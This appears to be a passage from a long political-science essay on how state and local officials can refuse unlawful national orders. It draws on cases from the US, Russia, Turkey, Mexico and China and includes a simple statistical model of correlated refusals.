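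The federal prosecution of Letitia James, New York's attorney general, failed. James had won a civil fraud case against Trump, who publicly demanded her prosecution. In October 2025 Lindsey Halligan, a newly installed US attorney and former personal lawyer of Trump's, obtained an indictment of James for mortgage fraud. A judge dismissed the case in November because Halligan's appointment was unlawful. Prosecutors then sought a new indictment twice, and grand juries refused both times. To punish an official this way, a president needs the cooperation of prosecutors, grand jurors, a judge and a trial jury, and only the prosecutors work for him.

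A president can also reward officials by having criminal charges against them dropped. In February 2025 the Justice Department moved to drop corruption charges against New York's mayor, Eric Adams, arguing partly that the case kept him from helping with immigration enforcement. Several prosecutors resigned rather than sign the request. Judge Dale Ho dismissed the case in April but wrote that it looked like a bargain, with the charges dropped in exchange for Adams's help on immigration. He also ruled that the government could not bring the charges again, so it could no longer use them to pressure Adams.

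Failed prosecutions are poor evidence that the threat of prosecution does not work, because officials who comply do not appear in any list of cases. In January 2026 the department sent subpoenas to Walz, the mayors of Minneapolis and St Paul, and other Minnesota officials. Governors and big-city mayors can afford to fight and may even gain votes by doing so, but a county clerk may quietly comply to avoid legal bills.

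### Russia's appointed governors

Russia's elected governors were powerful in the 1990s. Some withheld taxes, and many regions passed laws that contradicted federal ones. President Vladimir Putin began to limit their power in 2000. In September 2004, after terrorists seized a school in Beslan and more than 330 people died, he announced that he would end direct elections for governors. He said this would help the state fight terrorism, but he did not convincingly explain how.

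Under the law passed that December, Putin nominated each governor, subject to the regional parliament's approval. He could dissolve a parliament that kept rejecting his nominee, and he could dismiss a governor for losing his "confidence" without proving any offence. At first he kept most of the incumbents, who controlled the local political machines. The political scientists Ora John Reuter and Graeme Robertson found that governors who delivered votes for the ruling party were more likely to keep their posts, but good economic results made little difference.

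Over the following years the Kremlin replaced many established governors with outsiders, for much the same reason that Kenya's presidents rotated their officers. Russians call these governors Varangians, after the Norsemen who are supposed to have ruled the medieval Slavs. A Varangian depends on Moscow and has no local following to support him if he refuses an order. He may also be worse at the job. Georgy Boos, a politician from Moscow, became governor of Kaliningrad in 2005. In January 2010 about 10,000 people protested there against higher taxes and demanded his resignation, and the Kremlin did not reappoint him. Reuter has argued that newcomers like Boos won fewer votes for the ruling party because they had no political machine.

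Russia brought back elections for governors in 2012, but with rules that let the authorities keep most serious rivals off the ballot. In 2018, voters in Khabarovsk, in the far east, elected Sergei Furgal as a way to reject the Kremlin's incumbent. In July 2020, federal officers arrested Furgal over murders committed some fifteen years earlier and flew him to Moscow. Tens of thousands of people marched in his support for weeks. Putin replaced Furgal with an outsider, Mikhail Degtyarev, who won the next election. A court later sentenced Furgal to 22 years in prison. His public support did not protect him because the police and the courts answered to Moscow.

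### Turkey's trustees

Voters in Turkey elect their mayors, but the national government appoints provincial governors and runs the police. After a failed coup in 2016, an emergency decree let the government replace mayors accused of terrorism with "trustees" it chose, usually the provincial governor or one of his deputies. By 2019 it had taken over more than 90 of the 102 municipalities that the main Kurdish party had won in 2014. The government accused the mayors of helping the PKK, an armed Kurdish group. Courts convicted some of them, but many lost their posts before any trial.

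Voters often elected the same party again, and the government often removed the new mayors too. In April 2024 election officials in the city of Van gave the mayor's office to the ruling party's candidate, who had finished far behind. They reversed the decision after a day of large protests. Ten months later a court convicted the elected mayor, Abdullah Zeydan, and the government appointed a trustee.

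In Istanbul, a much bigger prize, Ekrem İmamoğlu of the main opposition party was elected mayor in 2019. Election officials annulled the result, and he won the rerun by a much larger margin. He became the likely challenger to President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. In March 2025 police arrested him, and a court jailed him pending trial on corruption charges, which he denies. Huge crowds protested, and the central bank spent tens of billions of dollars over the next few weeks to support the currency. His trial began a year later.

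The government suspended İmamoğlu but did not get control of the city. The judge had jailed him for alleged corruption rather than terrorism, so the city council, where his party had a majority, chose the acting mayor. A government gains much less from removing an official if it cannot also choose the successor.

### Why removal is harder in the United States

An American president can rarely choose who replaces a state or local official. If a jury had convicted James, New York's legislature would have filled her post. When Dugan resigned, Wisconsin's Democratic governor got to choose her replacement. State constitutions determine how governors take and leave office, and neither Congress nor the president can rewrite them. Russians also elected their governors before 2004, and Turks still elect their mayors, but Putin could end the Russian elections with an ordinary law, and Erdoğan's government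 could create trustees by decree to replace the mayors.

A replacement official also needs people who will obey. When a Turkish trustee takes over a town hall, the staff keep working and the city's police already answer to the national government. Papen's commissioners could also rely on existing staff and police in Prussia in 1932, once its officials decided not to resist. A president who somehow installed his own governor in California would still face the state's legislature and courts, and county sheriffs whom neither he nor the new governor had chosen.

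Local officials have less protection against their own state. Florida's constitution lets the governor suspend many elected officials. In August 2022, Ron DeSantis suspended Andrew Warren, the elected prosecutor in Tampa, who had pledged not to prosecute people over abortions, and named a replacement the same day. A federal judge found that the suspension violated the US and Florida constitutions but said he had no power to reverse it. Warren ran for his old job in 2024 and lost to the replacement. In such a state, a president who lacks the power to remove a local official can still get rid of one if the governor is willing to do it.

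## When local autonomy protects abuse

White officials in the South ran one of the most determined campaigns of local refusal in modern American history to defend racial segregation. They had loyal voters, their own police and friendly state courts, and they kept nearly all Black children in the South out of white schools for a decade after the US Supreme Court ruled segregated schools unconstitutional.

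### The resistance to *Brown*

When the Supreme Court decided *Brown v. Board of Education* in 1954, seventeen states required segregated schools. In a second ruling a year later, the Court told them to desegregate "with all deliberate speed". It left the timetable to federal trial judges, partly because they were close to local conditions.

Southern legislatures responded to *Brown v. Board of Education* with about 450 laws and resolutions over the next decade. Some declared the ruling void, which had no legal effect. Pupil placement laws worked much better. They let officials assign each child to a school using criteria that did not mention race, such as the child's academic preparation or the risk of disorder. A Black family that wanted a place in a white school had to apply alone and exhaust a series of appeals before a judge would hear the case. In 1958 the Supreme Court let Alabama's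 version stand because nothing in its text was discriminatory.

Virginia went further and required its governor to close any white school that a court ordered to admit Black pupils. In September 1958 Governor J. Lindsay Almond closed nine schools, leaving nearly 13,000 children without classes. Virginia's highest court and a federal court ruled against the closures on the same day in January 1959, and Almond gave in. Prince Edward County then shut its entire public school system for five years. State tuition grants and county tax credits helped pay for a new private academy for white children, while many of the county's 1,700 Black children got no formal schooling. The Supreme Court ruled in 1964 that a federal judge could make the county levy taxes to reopen its schools.

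In 1957, Governor Faubus of Arkansas used soldiers to keep nine Black students out of Central High School in Little Rock, and he withdrew them only after a federal judge ordered him to stop. A mob then surrounded the school, and the police took the students away for their safety. President Eisenhower sent about 1,000 paratroopers and took command of the state's National Guard, and the students started classes under military escort.

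The school board asked to delay desegregation for two and a half years because of the turmoil, and the Supreme Court refused in *Cooper v. Aaron* (1958). It held that the board could not postpone the students' rights because of violence that the governor and legislature had encouraged, and that its reading of the Constitution bound every state official, including those who had not been part of the *Brown* case. All nine justices signed the opinion individually to show that they agreed. Faubus closed the city's high schools for a year anyway, and local voters approved the closure by more than two to one.

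In the 1963–64 school year, 1.2 per cent of Black children in the eleven former Confederate states attended school with any white children, according to figures compiled by the political scientist Gerald Rosenberg. Even this figure overstates how much had changed, because it includes Black children whose schools had only one white pupil.

### What made the resistance effective

Southern governors had little to fear from the people they were harming. In Mississippi, about 7 per cent of Black adults were registered to vote in 1964. White voters rewarded defiance. Faubus was known as a moderate before Little Rock. The year after, he won his party's primary with more than two thirds of the vote, and he served six terms in all.

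Local police could do as much damage by staying away as by making arrests. In 1961, Birmingham's police commissioner kept his officers away for fifteen minutes so the Ku Klux Klan could beat the Freedom Riders, who were testing whether buses and stations had desegregated. Three years later, a deputy sheriff in Neshoba County, Mississippi, jailed three civil rights workers, released them at night, and then delivered them to Klansmen who murdered them. Mississippi charged nobody with murder until 2005.

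Local ties may have influenced even federal judges, who had jobs for life. Ronald Davies, who ordered Faubus to stop, was on temporary assignment from North Dakota. Harry Lemley, who later granted Little Rock's school board its delay, lived in Arkansas, and higher courts reversed him. Two cases are weak evidence, and some southern judges enforced *Brown* despite threats and the loss of their friends. Still, this pattern is the opposite of the one in the Chinese famine, where officials from outside the province did more harm.

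Money and votes eventually broke the resistance. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 let federal agencies cut off funds to schools that discriminated, and a year later Congress greatly increased those funds. Elizabeth Cascio and colleagues found that districts with more federal money at risk in 1966 were more likely to desegregate, but only just enough to keep the money. In 1968 the Supreme Court also stopped tolerating delay and demanded plans that would work immediately. By the 1970–71 school year, according to Rosenberg, 86 per cent of Black children in the South attended school with white children.

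The Voting Rights Act of 1965 suspended literacy tests and sent federal examiners to register voters where local registrars would not. States with a history of discrimination also needed federal approval before changing their election rules. By 1967 about 60 per cent of Black adults in Mississippi were registered.

### Closed regimes inside a democracy

Schools were one part of a larger system. Mickey (2015) argues in *Paths Out of Dixie* that the southern states were pockets of authoritarian rule inside a democratic country from the 1890s until the early 1970s. Conservative Democrats built them to protect their own careers, white supremacy and a supply of cheap farm labour. The states' rulers could also use force against white workers. During the national textile strike of 1934, Georgia's governor declared martial law and had the National Guard put hundreds of strikers in a camp (Scalawag,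 *Robert Mickey, Paths Out of Dixie*, 2015).

Political scientists call this subnational authoritarianism, and it exists in many democracies. Gibson's *Boundary Control* (2005) explains how it survives. The much stronger side in a conflict wants to keep everyone else out, while the weaker side wants to bring in allies. An authoritarian governor therefore tries to keep disputes local, and his opponents try to interest the national press, parties, courts or president.

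A governor who wants to keep outsiders out first needs control at home, usually through a dominant party. He also needs influence in the national capital, so that politicians there have a reason to leave him alone. And he tries to control the links between local and national politics, such as federal money, party nominations and the flow of information.

José Murat, who became governor of the Mexican state of Oaxaca in 1998, suspended or removed the authorities in 140 of its 570 municipalities within five years. In 2000 Mexico elected Vicente Fox, its first president in seven decades from outside Murat's party. Fox's victory strengthened Murat, because Murat's rivals within the party lost their posts in the national government. Fox also needed the cooperation of governors like Murat and had little reason to challenge them. Murat's chosen successor won narrowly in 2004, amid reports of widespread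 fraud.

Carlos Juárez and his wife had dominated politics in Santiago del Estero, a poor Argentine province, for decades. The murders of two young women, which people linked to the provincial elite and security services, led to large protests and national news coverage. In April 2004 President Néstor Kirchner removed the governor, Juárez's wife, and appointed his own administrator, which Argentina's constitution, unlike the American one, allows.

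The American South fits Gibson's account well. In the 1930s, President Franklin Roosevelt told Black leaders that he could not support an anti-lynching bill, because southerners held key posts on most congressional committees and would block everything else he asked for. Southern states had leverage over Washington through their votes in Congress as well as through their staff and jails.

Southern officials also tried to cut their opponents off from outside help. In 1956 Alabama went to court to expel the NAACP, the national organisation behind the *Brown* lawsuits, and demanded the names of its members. A state judge banned the organisation and fined it $100,000 for refusing to hand over the names. The US Supreme Court ruled on the case four times before the NAACP could work in Alabama again in 1964.

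### Riker's charge and Grumbach's evidence

The political scientist William Riker concluded in 1964 that anyone who disapproved of racism in the United States should disapprove of federalism. He thought it had mainly benefited southern whites by leaving them free to oppress Black people. He also argued that federalism was neither necessary nor sufficient for freedom. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, his examples were Britain, which was free under a centralised government, and Brazil, which was federal under the dictator Getúlio Vargas. Brazil is a poor example, because Vargas ruled the states through his own appointees and had their flags publicly burned.

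Riker was largely right about the century after the Civil War. But federalism also gave Black Americans some places where they were freer. In the 1850s, some Northern states passed personal liberty laws to protect fugitives from slavery while the national government was hunting them. A more centralised United States might have ended segregation sooner, but it might also have enforced slavery more widely.

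In *Reimagining the American Union*, Legomsky (2025) argues that state government is the root cause of the gravest threats to American democracy and should be abolished.

Newer evidence suggests that states can weaken democracy. In *Laboratories of Democratic Backsliding*, Grumbach (2022) scored the states from 2000 to 2018 on 51 indicators, including waiting times at polling places, voter registration rules and gerrymandering (drawing electoral districts to favour one party). When Republicans took full control of a state's government, its score fell by almost half a standard deviation compared with other states. Close competition between the parties, polarisation and changes in a state's racial make-up explained much less of the change in scores.

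North Carolina was among the most democratic states in 2000 and close to the bottom by 2018. Republicans won both houses of its legislature in 2010 and redrew its districts. In 2018 they won 50.3 per cent of the two-party vote for Congress and 10 of the state's 13 seats.

A state's score depends partly on what one counts as democratic. Grumbach's index rewards same-day voter registration, and someone who worries more about fraud would score some states differently. Gerrymandering, which accounts for much of the fall, is harder to dispute. Democrats do it too. In 2025, after Texas had redrawn its map to favor Republicans, California's voters approved one designed to win Democrats more seats. This is all far less severe than segregation, when most Black southerners could not vote. In *Challenges to Subnational Democracy in the United States, Past and Present*, Mickey (2022) argues that the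 current threat comes from competition between national parties, although state politicians carry it out.

### Gerken's reply and a national floor

The law professor Heather Gerken has answered Riker's charge most directly, in *A New Progressive Federalism*. She accepts that people have used states' rights to defend slavery and segregation, but argues that states can no longer keep Washington out of whole areas of policy. The national government can therefore protect minorities when it needs to and leave local power alone the rest of the time.

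She also argues that local power helps minorities in a way that court-enforced rights cannot. A group that is always outvoted nationally can be the majority in a city such as Atlanta and govern there, not just object. Abolishing local power to stop racists would also take away that chance to govern. She cites economists at George Mason University who found that Black employment rises under Black mayors. When San Francisco and Massachusetts issued marriage licences to same-sex couples, the rest of the country could see that none of the predicted disorder followed.

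Gerken assumes that Washington will step in, which is the weak point in her argument. In a later lecture, *Federalism and Nationalism*, she observes that when the national government fails to impose a uniform policy, it usually lacks political will, not legal authority. Lack of will was also much of the problem under segregation. The Fifteenth Amendment had let Congress protect Black voters since 1870, but Congress passed no civil rights law between 1875 and 1957. The Supreme Court had narrowed the amendment's reach, but Roosevelt's calculation about the lynching bill was political.

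The national government may also do the harm. In 1964 Mississippi's officials failed to prosecute killings and the federal government stepped in, but in Minnesota in 2026 federal officials kept the state's investigators out. *Agonistic Federalism* argues that the older, more cooperative models of federalism no longer fit the facts.

A more modest view is that neither centralisation nor local power is better in itself. Gerken, in *Federalism as the New Nationalism*, describes them as two means to the same end, a well-functioning democracy. If so, a country can let its regions differ as long as national law guarantees everyone a minimum set of rights, including the vote. Protect Democracy's *How did we get here* calls for national policy to protect democratic institutions in every state.

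National minimum standards for voting rights would have helped Black southerners enormously, but the effect of such standards depends on who defines and enforces them. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down the formula for deciding which states needed federal approval for new election rules, and many states then tightened their rules. The Trump administration also set national election standards by attaching conditions it considered necessary for security to FEMA grants. A party that controls the federal government could use the same power to make voting harder nationwide.

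### Which refusals deserve protection?

One possible rule would protect officials who decline to help the national government, but not those who deny people their rights. American law already draws roughly this line, since the rule against commandeering does not protect a sheriff who violates the Constitution. The proposed rule would protect the Maine officials who withheld the state's voter list, the many jails that refused detainers, and the acting mayor of Brussels, who would not hand out yellow stars. It would not protect Faubus, who used soldiers to turn children away from a school.

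Virginia's school closures are a harder case because Prince Edward County could say that it had merely stopped providing a service. The Birmingham police, similarly, just stayed away from a bus station. The rule has to separate help the national government wants from services officials owe to residents. The county owed its children an education, and the police owed the Freedom Riders protection. The Alabama probate judges who stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone also fail this version of the rule.

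A rule against denying legal rights would have condemned Massachusetts's jury trial law of 1855, because it interfered with the right that *Prigg* had recognised for slave owners. The rule's value therefore depends on whose rights the law recognises and how it defines them.

Officials can protect dangerous people just by refusing to use force. In 1923 the army commander in Bavaria refused to close the Nazi party's newspaper, and weeks later the party attempted a coup. A sheriff who will not take a gun from a man threatening his own family is also only declining to act. A rule that protects only inaction would cover both officials but not Brazil's governors, who restricted their own residents by closing shops against the president's wishes and probably saved lives.

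A useful test is whether the people harmed by a local refusal can vote and go to court. Black southerners mostly could not vote, and state courts were hostile to them. A citizen who thinks a sanctuary policy has made the county less safe can campaign against the sheriff. The test is little help when those harmed are a minority that can vote but always loses, such as the residents of Rio's favelas, where state police kill people with the approval of most voters.

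The best rule is probably to presume that officials are right when they keep their own staff from being used to coerce people, as long as anyone harmed by the refusal can vote and sue. This rule would get some cases wrong, including Bavaria. It also needs a national government strong enough to act against a governor like Faubus, and that government could use the same power against a mayor who has done nothing illegal. Requiring a court ruling before the national government uses force against local refusal would have allowed Eisenhower's use of the Insurrection Act but not the use Trump threatened in Minneapolis. A federal court had ordered the school to admit the students before Eisenhower acted, whereas no court had found that Minneapolis was breaking the law by keeping its police out of immigration enforcement.

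## How far local refusals are independent of one another

The protection that comes from having many state and local offices depends less on their number than on how closely their decisions are linked. The United States has fifty governors and more than 3,000 elected sheriffs, and a president would struggle to persuade or frighten each of them separately. But if most of them follow the same party or rely on the same court ruling, a president who wins over the party or the court may gain the cooperation of hundreds of offices at once.

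Statisticians measure the link between officials' decisions as a correlation. It is 0 when one official's decision doesn't help predict another's, and 1 when the two always act alike. A common cause, such as a party, a funder or a shared AI supplier, can make many offices comply or refuse together.

### Ten offices and one unlawful order

Suppose a national government sends an unlawful order to ten offices and needs all ten to comply. If each office complies with probability 0.8 and they decide independently, the chance that all ten comply is 0.8 to the tenth power, or 10.7 per cent. Almost nine times out of ten, at least one office refuses and the order fails.

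Now suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that one shared decision settles what all ten do, for instance because they all follow a party leader. That decision also goes in favour of complying with probability 0.8, so no single office has become more obedient. The chance that all ten comply is now:

0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.107 = 0.315

With the shared decision, the chance that all the offices comply is about 31.5 per cent, almost three times as high as if they decided independently. Adding more offices barely lowers that chance, because most of the risk comes from the shared decision. Fifty independent offices would all comply about once in 70,000 attempts, compared with 24 per cent of the time under the shared decision.

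A second calculation asks how many independent offices a group of linked ones is worth. Survey statisticians do something similar when they interview several people from the same village, who tend to give similar answers. If every pair among n offices has the same correlation ρ, the share that complies varies as much as it would among this many independent offices:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Fifty states with a correlation of 0.3 therefore count as 50 divided by 15.7, or about three, independent states. The result never exceeds 1/ρ, or 3.3 here, however many offices there are, so 3,000 sheriffs with the same correlation would count as hardly more than the fifty states do.

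The two calculations describe the same kind of link, since a 30 per cent chance of a shared decision gives each pair of offices a correlation of 0.3. But we cannot use the effective number to calculate how often every office complies. Ten offices with that correlation have an effective number of 2.7, and using 2.7 instead of ten in the first calculation would give a 55 per cent chance that all comply, when the true figure is 31.5 per cent.

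### What the models leave out

Whether correlation weakens resistance depends on how many refusals it takes to stop an order, though it is a weakness in both models. If the government needs only five of the ten offices to comply, it will get them 99.4 per cent of the time when the offices decide independently. The shared decision lowers this to 93.6 per cent, because all ten may now refuse together. When officials decide separately, at least one is likely to refuse, but a mass refusal is very unlikely.

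The models also treat every office as equally important and every pair of offices as equally linked. But California's refusal to help with deportations matters far more than Wyoming's, and neighbouring states often behave alike. The simulations of American elections in *Exploring Unpopular Presidential Elections* (2012) had to allow for such links because southern states east of Texas often vote similarly.

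Real officials also watch one another. A governor who sees a colleague refuse and stay in office may be more willing to refuse too. A government that knows this can start with the weakest office, or punish the first official who refuses to deter the rest. Nobody has measured the correlation for unlawful orders, which are rare, so 0.8 and 0.3 are only illustrations.

The most serious omission for the United States is that some correlations between states' refusals are probably negative. An order from a Republican president may make Republican governors more willing to comply and Democratic ones less willing. Such a president will almost never get all fifty states to comply but can easily get about half. That is enough to deport many people from Texas, but not to obtain every state's voter roll.

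### Party as a common cause

Madison expected state politicians to side with their states against the national government. In *From Sovereignty and Process to Administration and Politics*, Bulman-Pozen (2014) draws on Larry Kramer's work to explain that Madison did not foresee national parties, which soon gave state politicians a reason to side with their allies in Washington. Kramer thought parties protected the states anyway. He described them as loose alliances without much of a programme, in which politicians in Washington respected state officials because they needed their help to win elections.

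In *Partisan Federalism* (2014), Bulman-Pozen argues that states oppose federal policy mostly because the other party controls Washington, and hardly at all because they are states. In 2010, Republican officials in 27 states sued to stop President Obama's health care law. No Democratic state official joined them, although the law put the same demands on every state. Bulman-Pozen does not claim that party explains everything states do.

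*The Increasingly United States* (2018), by the political scientist Daniel Hopkins, shows that Americans' votes for governor follow their votes for president much more closely than they did a few decades ago. Hopkins attributes this partly to people giving up local newspapers and television for national news. There are exceptions, such as Vermont, which in 2024 voted heavily for Kamala Harris and re-elected a Republican governor by an even larger margin.

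Some governors have turned down large sums of money for reasons that seem partisan. Several Republican governors and legislatures rejected money from President Obama's 2009 economic stimulus for extending unemployment benefits, and the governors of Ohio and Florida later each gave up hundreds of millions of dollars for railways. Conlan and Posner (2016), in *American Federalism in an Era of Partisan Polarization*, call the refusal of unemployment money unprecedented at a time of high unemployment and state deficits. But they found that budget officials from all levels of government worked together unusually closely to spend the rest of the stimulus. Programmes with established professional networks ran most smoothly, so shared training, like shared politics, can lead officials to cooperate.

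State attorneys general show the party divide most clearly. Most of them are elected, and they decide whether their state sues the federal government. The Progressive State Leaders Committee's *Ongoing court cases and litigation* lists suits against the Trump administration that Democratic attorneys general lead or join. Those from October 2026 alone cover fuel economy, power plant emissions, money laundering and the technology for paying unemployment benefits. Attorneys general in Republican states rarely join such suits, although those states also have power plants and unemployed residents.

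In October 2025, many states sued because the administration planned to stop food aid during the government shutdown. In Kansas, Kentucky and Pennsylvania, the Democratic governors joined the suit but the Republican attorneys general did not. Each pair served the same residents, so local needs cannot explain why they disagreed.

The same attorneys general often work together when the opponent is a company. More than forty of them, from both parties, sued Meta in 2023 over harm to children. They can also unite against Washington when it threatens their own powers. In May 2025, forty attorneys general from both parties urged Congress not to stop states from regulating artificial intelligence.

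Gardner (2014), a law professor who replied to Bulman-Pozen, accepted her description but feared that partisan federalism could undermine the protection of liberty, which he considers the main purpose of American federalism. Bulman-Pozen's account offers some reassurance, since the party out of power in Washington will always control some states, but this does little for people in the other states. A Floridian who fears an abuse by a Republican president gains only a little from Illinois's refusal to take part.

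### Opposition governors who cooperate

Officials from the opposition party do not necessarily refuse, either. The FBI runs task forces that include state and local police, and in 2025 President Trump issued a memorandum on political violence that critics say directs these task forces against protest and speech. The New Republic contacted all 24 Democratic governors for *Blue State Governors Are Rolling Over for Trump's FBI* (Boguslaw, 2026). None said they would move to end their police forces' participation, and only two answered at any length.

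A governor who doesn't answer a magazine's questions hasn't necessarily agreed to anything, and leaving the task forces would be risky because they also investigate terrorism. But a president who wanted to misuse the task forces would already have local officers from every state working on them. The sheriffs Thompson studied complied with detainers at nearly the same rate whatever their party, and the task force officers' shared outlook may likewise matter more than who governs their state.

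### The Republicans who refused in 2020

After losing the 2020 election, President Trump asked Republican officials in several states to overturn the result. Joe Biden had won by 74 electoral votes, so Trump needed officials in at least three states to comply. *I Just Want to Find 11,780 Votes*, a chapter of the House select committee's report on the attack of 6 January 2021, estimates that Trump and his inner circle pressured or publicly condemned state and local officials at least 200 times.

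Trump's best-known target was Brad Raffensperger, Georgia's secretary of state. On 2 January 2021, after Georgia had recounted every ballot by hand, Trump asked Raffensperger to find 11,780 votes, one more than Biden's margin, and warned him that he might be committing a crime. Raffensperger refused. Governor Brian Kemp had already refused to call the legislature into session to choose new electors, because state law did not allow it. Raffensperger later also withheld the state's voter roll from the Justice Department.

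Republicans elsewhere gave similar answers. Rusty Bowers, the speaker of Arizona's House, told Trump and his lawyer Rudy Giuliani that he would not break his oath. Giuliani replied, "aren't we all Republicans here?" The majority leader of Michigan's Senate told Trump at the White House that Trump had lost and that the legislature would follow the law. The four Republicans on the board that runs Arizona's largest county voted with its one Democrat to certify the result.

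These refusals were not fully independent. The officials had the same evidence, which showed no widespread fraud, and every state's law gave the choice of electors to its voters. In this case, both worked against the president. One refusal also made another easier. After Raffensperger's conversation with Trump leaked, the chairman of the Arizona county board decided not to return a call from the White House.

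Some Republicans helped Trump, and others wavered. In Wayne County, Michigan, which includes Detroit, two Republican members of the election board voted against certifying the result, then voted to certify it that same evening. Trump called them shortly afterwards. By the next evening both had signed statements trying to take back their votes to certify, but the statements had no legal effect.

Bryan Cutler, the speaker of Pennsylvania's House, told Trump that the legislature could not appoint new electors, but he also signed a letter encouraging members of Congress to object to the state's electoral votes. He said he was concerned about how the election had been run. The letter asked others to act, whereas appointing electors would have required Cutler and his colleagues to break state law themselves. Officials may find it easier to support an unlawful plan than to carry out their own part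 of it.

### Indiana's vote on redistricting

In 2025, Trump pressed Republican states to redraw their congressional districts before the 2026 elections. Indiana's proposed map would have broken up the state's two Democratic districts and probably given Republicans all nine seats. A legislature may generally redraw districts for party advantage, so the legislators did not have the law as clearly on their side as the officials did in 2020, but they could still refuse.

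The Indiana House approved the map, but on 11 December 2025 the state Senate rejected it by 31 votes to 19. Twenty-one of the 40 Republican senators voted against it (Davies and Smith, *Senate Republicans reject Trump's plea for gerrymandered maps*, 2025). Many said their constituents overwhelmingly opposed the plan, and some resented the pressure. At least a dozen legislators had reported bomb threats, false emergency calls that sent police to their homes, or similar attacks. Ballotpedia's *Indiana Senate votes against new all-Republican congressional map* (2025) also noted reports that the administration had suggested Indiana's federal funding could depend on the vote.

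The bill needed 26 votes, so at least 15 Republicans had to join the ten Democrats to stop it. The senators' decisions were probably linked, because they met constantly and their leader, Rodric Bray, had said for weeks that the plan lacked support. This made it easier to vote no, since each senator could expect others to share the blame.

Trump endorsed challengers to seven of the eight dissenting senators who were running again in 2026, and six of the eight lost in the May primary. Before the vote, a former Republican legislator had told the Associated Press that the national groups behind the challengers did not understand Indiana because they skipped its barbecues and church fish fries (Bauer (2026), *Trump's influence tested in Indiana primaries after failed redistricting push*). Spending on broadcast advertising for the state Senate primaries rose from about $250,000 in 2024 to $13.5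 million in 2026, according to Governing's *Trump-Backed Wins Remake Indiana’s Political Landscape* (2026). One of the two surviving senators, Spencer Deery, led by three votes on election night, and the state's highest court did not declare him the winner until September (Knutson (2026), *Indiana Supreme Court declares key GOP redistricting holdout victor*).

Cassel (2026) reported in *Bray won't seek another term as Senate leader after redistricting fight* that Bray's own term runs until 2028, but he gave up the leadership to protect his supporters from similar challenges. Republican senators then endorsed Chris Garten, who had backed the new map, to succeed him (Thorp, 2026, *Republicans endorse Garten to lead Indiana Senate*).

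But in the November general election, Democrats gained 16 seats in the Indiana House. Governor Mike Braun, who had campaigned against the dissenting senators, then said that only an idiot would expect the plan to return in the next session (Davis 2026, *Will Indiana Republicans Break Up Black Voting Districts in 2027?*). The refusal ended several careers, but it protected the two districts for the 2026 election and perhaps for longer.

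### What the refusers had in common

Local ties help explain how these officials could refuse, because voters in their own states or districts had elected them and the president could not dismiss them. But local ties do not explain why these particular officials refused, since colleagues with the same kind of ties did what Trump wanted. Burt Jones, a Georgia state senator in 2020, was one of the false electors who claimed that Trump had won the state. Nineteen Indiana senators voted for the new map, and they presumably had similar ties to their districts.

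Term length seems to have mattered in Indiana. Every seat in the state House was up for election in 2026, and only 12 of about 70 Republicans there voted against the map. Senators serve four years, and 13 of the 21 Republicans who voted no in the Senate were not running that year. The other eight voted no even though they had to face Republican voters within five months. Term length cannot explain the whole difference between the chambers, because the House's Republican leaders also supported the map more firmly than Bray did.

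Local elections protect an official from the president only if local voters judge the official for themselves. Jesse Crosson, a political scientist at Purdue University, told Medill (2026), Northwestern University's journalism school, that most people lack the time or information to assess candidates in a party primary. He thought this made Trump's endorsement worth far more than money. In such a primary, local voters can end an official's career on the president's advice, even though their votes are supposed to make the official independent of Washington.

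Georgia's voters were less predictable. Kemp and Raffensperger both beat Trump-backed challengers in the 2022 primaries, though they were well-known incumbents. When Raffensperger ran for governor in 2026, he won only 14 per cent of the Republican primary vote, according to NTD's *Lt. Gov. Burt Jones, Rick Jackson Head to GOP Runoff* (2026). Jones, the former false elector, took 37 per cent but lost the runoff to Rick Jackson, a billionaire who had repeated Trump's false claims about the 2020 election (Democracy Docket's *Election denier Rick Jackson wins Georgia GOP governor primary runoff* (2026)).

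## How records and automatic monitoring let national governments bypass local officials

State and local officials have leverage only over what the national government must get from them. In 2020 President Trump needed Georgia's officials because nobody else could change the state's vote count. He would not have needed them for a list of Georgia's Medicaid patients, because a federal agency already had one. When a government can get what it wants from a database or a sensor, a local official's refusal to supply it may have no effect, even if the official keeps the job.

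### Why China introduced village elections and then weakened them

*The Rise and Fall of Local Elections in China* (Martinez-Bravo, Padró i Miquel and colleagues, 2022) argues that autocrats allow local elections when their bureaucracy is too weak to supervise local officials, and take power back as the bureaucracy grows stronger.

In their model, a government needs local officials to do things such as build roads and enforce limits on births. The officials would rather avoid the work or enrich themselves, and their distant superiors cannot easily see what they do. The government can hire more supervisors and collect better information, which takes money and time. Or it can let villagers choose the official, since they already know whether he built the road. Elections take little of either, but an official who needs the villagers' votes has little reason to enforce an order they hate. As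 the bureaucracy gets better at monitoring officials, the government gains less from having villagers do it.

China in the 1980s had about 700,000 village governments and a poor central government. After a reform in 1987, villagers began to elect their village chairman, whom the Communist Party had previously appointed. The party still appointed the village's party secretary. SCCEI's *Why Did China Experiment with and then Abandon Village Elections?*, a summary from a Stanford research centre, describes a study that used records and surveys from 217 villages. Higher authorities decided when each village would first vote, and the timing was unrelated to a long list of village characteristics, so the researchers could compare villages that had begun voting with villages that had not yet done so.

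Elected chairmen spent more on popular projects such as roads and irrigation. They also leased less land to businesses, about 61 mu (four hectares) less than the average of 111 mu, which left more for households. But they were worse at carrying out unpopular orders. Villages granted an average of one more exemption from the one-child policy per village every ten years, and higher governments became slightly less likely to take village land for projects such as highways. Chairmen who enforced unpopular policies were less likely to win re-election. Funding from higher governments did not change when villages began voting, so it probably does not explain these results.

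Between 1980 and 2015 government revenue grew more than twentyfold, and from the early 2000s county governments began taking back control of villages. Some made villages ask permission to spend their own funds, or placed university students and county officials in village governments to monitor them. SCCEI reports that when a county's revenue rose by one standard deviation relative to its economy, the number of policies that village chairmen signed alone fell by 0.42 standard deviations, and more policies also needed the party secretary's signature.

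Villages far from the county seat lost less of their autonomy. The pattern held when Martinez-Bravo and colleagues accounted for each village's wealth and its importance to the county's finances, which makes it less likely that remote villages kept more autonomy only because they mattered less to the county. Growing capacity probably explains only part of the loss of autonomy, because counties did not grow richer at random and China's national leaders also changed during these years. But a change of leaders would not easily explain why remote villages lost less. Distance may protect villages less in future, because cameras and online payment systems can send information from a remote village about as easily as from a nearby one.

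### Pollution monitors that report directly to Beijing

Chinese cities used to measure their own air pollution and report the results to Beijing, which used them to judge local leaders. Dalia Ghanem and Junjie Zhang found that about half of the cities they studied reported suspicious figures, with too many days just inside the limit for clean air. These cities were quietly refusing a central directive, because changing the numbers was easier than closing a factory.

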